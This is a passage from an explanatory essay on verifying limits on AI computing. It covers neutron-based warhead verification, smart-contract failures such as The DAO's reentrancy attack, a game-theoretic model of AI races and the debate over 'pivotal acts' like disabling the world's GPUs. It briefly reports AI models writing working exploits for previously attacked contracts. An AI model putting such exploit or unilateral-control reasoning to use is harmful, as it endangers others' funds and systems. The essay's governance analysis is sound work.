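1. Neutrons shine through an object onto a grid of detectors, which count hits without any electronics. The template would produce tᵢ hits in detector i. The pattern of these numbers would reveal the design.
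2. The host secretly loads each detector beforehand with N − tᵢ hits, where N is a number that both sides know.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set of loaded detectors to use with the template and which to use with the second object.
4. After the exposure, they read the totals.

If an object produces xᵢ hits in detector i, the total is

(N − tᵢ) + xᵢ.

For a genuine warhead, xᵢ equals tᵢ, so every detector reads N, apart from random variation, and the inspectors see a uniform grid. The variation also reveals nothing about the design if the host loads the detectors with the same kind of variation. If N were 5,000, every reading would vary by about 70, whatever the warhead's design.

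Step 3 makes it hard for the host to cheat. He could bring a fake warhead and load one set of detectors to match it, but this would work only if the inspectors paired that set with the fake. They would do so half the time, so he would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five such rounds.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with real neutrons and detectors. They used blocks of steel and aluminium instead of warheads, and could tell when the arrangement had changed. A group at MIT has tested a related method that relies on how atomic nuclei absorb and re-emit radiation. No treaty has used either method. Both can show that two objects match, but not that the host has declared all its warheads. The possibility of incomplete declarations is also the main gap in checking AI computing under a treaty.

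Political agreement, rather than good instruments, created the arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1987 and again in 1991, and the agreements gave each side the right to inspect. Under New START, the 2010 successor to those treaties, inspectors counted objects under covers on the noses of missiles. If the host said an object was not nuclear, they could use radiation detectors to confirm it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, not because of any fault in the detectors, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after relations over Ukraine had collapsed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

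Still, verification affects which agreements are possible. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Partly for that reason, they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. If either side had known how to identify underground tests remotely, they might have agreed to a broader ban. The public checked very little in any of these cases. The inspectors worked for governments, which kept most of the detailed findings to themselves.

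### Smart contracts and The DAO

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly, so normally no single person can change it. Anyone can read the program before using it. Smart contracts therefore come close to the ideal of a published rule that is enforced automatically.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain as a smart contract. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, from thousands of people. Its terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it. On 17 June somebody used the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. In simplified form, the attack worked like this:

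1. The attacker, with a balance of 100, asks to withdraw it.
2. The fund sends 100 to a program that the attacker controls. It has not yet reduced his recorded balance.
3. On receiving the money, the attacker's program immediately asks to withdraw again. The record still shows 100, so the fund sends another 100, and so on.

Developers had publicly described this kind of bug days earlier, and The DAO's creators had replied that its funds were not at risk. The code had run exactly as written, and someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was therefore his.

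Most Ethereum users who took a position disagreed. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87 per cent supported changing the ledger to return investors' money, although the owners of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part. On 20 July most of the network adopted the change. A minority refused on principle and still maintains the original ledger, called Ethereum Classic. Even people who had chosen a system because nobody could overrule the code overruled it when the result seemed clearly wrong, and they could do so because they ran the network themselves.

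Trying to prove that the fund never paid anyone more than her balance would have exposed the bug, because the claim was false. Developers now use such proofs quite widely, with some success. Runtime Verification proved that the contract that takes deposits for Ethereum's current security system worked correctly before it opened, and found several faults in the process. The contract has taken in deposits worth tens of billions of dollars since 2020, and nobody has stolen them.

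Other contracts that had passed expert scrutiny have lost a great deal:

- **Euler (2023).** Attackers took $197 million from a lending service after several firms had audited it. They exploited a function that its developers had added later and that failed to check whether a borrower could still cover her debts. The money eventually came back.
- **Bybit (2025).** Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from a currency exchange. Runtime Verification had formally verified an early version of the wallet contract that the exchange used, and the contract did what its owners had signed. But the thieves had altered the web page on which they approved transactions, so they signed something other than what they saw.
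- **Balancer (2025).** An attacker exploited tiny rounding errors in a trading service and took more than $100 million. Four security firms had examined the code over the years.

The failures in these cases lay in later changes, in what people saw when they signed, and in arithmetic that reviewers thought harmless. The cases do not show how often verified contracts fail, because attackers concentrate on the contracts that hold the most money, whose developers can also afford audits. Publication also helps attackers. In a 2025 study from Anthropic's research fellowship, AI models wrote working attacks for about half of 405 contracts that people had previously exploited.

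Users still put billions of dollars into smart contracts, perhaps partly because they choose which contracts to use and how much to risk, but a data centre's owner can't choose a different limiter.

### How a checkable limit could help rivals cooperate

Suppose a state is about to build a powerful enforcement system, and a rival fears the state will use it for conquest. The rival may rush to build its own system or attack first. If the rival could check a proof that the state's system will cut power only to sites above an agreed limit, it would have less reason to do either. The state would benefit too, because it would be less likely to be attacked.

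Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA contains a small game-theoretic model of such a choice. Two players each decide whether to race ahead with mainstream AI or to use powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees until the acute risk period is over. The safe route takes ten years, yields about 17 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI during that time, and reduces the chance of a catastrophic accident from 50 to 0.6 per cent. Winning the race without an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone. The table gives the expected value for the first player.

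| | Rival chooses safety | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses safety | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| First player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The numbers follow from a few assumptions. If both players race, each has an even chance of winning. A loser keeps a tenth of the winner's value, and half of all races end in an accident, so each player's expected value is 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2, or about 0.28. A player who races against a safe rival wins 95 per cent of the time but still faces the 50 per cent risk of an accident.

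Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each player does best by choosing safety if the other does, and by racing if the other races. What matters is therefore how confident each is about the other. If q is the probability that the rival chooses safety, then choosing safety is better when

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 57 per cent. A certificate that raised a state's confidence in its rival from 40 to 90 per cent would change its best choice. The model itself has no variable for verification. Dalrymple discusses rivals checking each other's certificates elsewhere in the thesis, but this calculation shows why such checks might matter.

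Dalrymple's formulas also show when proof that a rival is being safe would not persuade a player to follow. If the safe route took 20 years and yielded 3 per cent of the value in the meantime, each player would get about 0.37 when both choose safety, while one who raced against a safe rival would get about 0.49. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would rather be safe together than race together, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. At 30 years, both would prefer racing together to being safe together, which Dalrymple calls deadlock.

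Another assumption matters even more for outsiders. Dalrymple assumes that the loser of a race to a safe design keeps at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because the design would serve many parties. If the loser kept only a tenth, as in a mainstream race, mutual safety would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.66. Racing against a safe rival would still be worth 0.48, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. With the other numbers unchanged, the loser has to keep about half for cooperation to remain the best reply to cooperation.

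So the model supports mutual verification only if the winner shares. A proof that the limiter follows lines (1) and (2) does not show that the winner will share. States would have to add sharing to the specification or secure it some other way, and ARIA now doubts that they will agree on such arrangements in time.

### Pivotal acts

Some people would rather not wait for agreement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "pivotal act" for a single action that greatly improves humanity's prospects, above all by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is using an AI system to melt all the world's graphics processors, which he offers as a rough stand-in for whatever a developer might really do.

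The argument for such an act is that a single reckless developer could cause a disaster, and a rule that needs everyone's consent gives that developer a veto. States already enforce laws against people who never agreed to them. If the danger is close and negotiations are failing, waiting for consent could kill everyone.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and mathematician, criticised the idea in his 2022 essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He is concerned with the effects of a company merely planning to shut down its competitors by force. Other people have good reason to fear such a company, so they are less likely to share safety research with it and more likely to race against it. Its own staff may distrust each other over whose values the system will serve. Critch also thinks the argument underestimates the alternatives, because an AI system powerful enough to disable the world's hardware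 should also be able to help demonstrate the danger and persuade governments to act. He would rather many institutions brought about the same outcome together than have one company impose it.

A public proof answers part of this criticism. If staff and rivals can verify that the system will stop dangerous training and do nothing else, they have less to fear from its owner. But people will start to fear the system when they learn of the plan, before there is a finished proof to check. In Dalrymple's model the safe route takes ten years, which gives a frightened rival ample time to race or attack. Critch's alternative may also be too slow, since persuading governments could take longer than a reckless developer needs.

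davidad's 2022 plan lies somewhere between the two positions. Its stakeholders would bargain over the policy and approve it before deployment. However, it also mentions a "founding coalition", which might decide how long the system's top-level policy stays in force, perhaps for several decades. The plan does not settle who may join the coalition, or what happens to people whose representatives lose the vote.

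### Assurance, consent and control

The argument about unilateral action often runs together three things that an outsider might want:

- **Assurance** means having good reason to believe what the system will do.
- **Consent** means having agreed to be subject to it, with a real chance to refuse.
- **Control** means being able to change or stop it.

Suppose a state hides software in the power equipment of foreign data centres so that it can shut them down from abroad. It then publishes a perfect proof that this limiter obeys lines (1) and (2), and foreign experts confirm that the hidden software is the proven program. Even with this complete assurance, the other governments would still regard the limiter as an attack, because nobody asked them and they cannot switch it off. The proof might calm them somewhat by ruling out worse uses, but it would also prove that the threat is real.

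The same program could enforce the same rule on very different terms:

| Who runs the limiter | Assurance | Consent | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national regulator, at home | Proof and inspections | Through an elected parliament | Courts, appeals and elections |
| A treaty organisation | Proof and joint inspections | Member states ratify the treaty | Votes among members, and withdrawal |
| One state, in other countries | Proof, if outsiders can examine the software | None | None, unless they remove it |

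Assurance can support consent and control. A state can hardly give meaningful consent to a limiter whose behaviour it can't predict, and an owner can't appeal against a cut if nobody can establish whether the cut broke the rule. But people can have both with little assurance. Swiss voters accepted the first internet voting system through their elected governments, which could suspend it and eventually did, although for three years no outsider had checked it properly.

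A proof can even help to share control. Suppose five states run the limiter under a treaty and add another line to its rule, where k(t) is the number of member states that have signed the request to cut:

(5) ∀t: Cut(t) → k(t) ≥ 3

No state can now use or block the limiter alone. The proof would cover this line as easily as the others. If the treaty required all five signatures instead, each state could block cuts at home and protect its own forbidden data centre. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have much the same veto over action against themselves. With three signatures, three states can punish one that breaks the rule, but they can also punish an innocent state they dislike. Line (1) would protect the innocent state as long as its readings stayed below the limit, unless the same three could also vote to lower the limit.

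States also keep some control by reserving the right to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing so. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Negotiators of a limiter treaty could require a longer notice period, and a proof could guarantee that the limiter keeps working until that period ends. But governments that can't leave quickly have to be more careful about what they sign, and some would probably refuse to sign.
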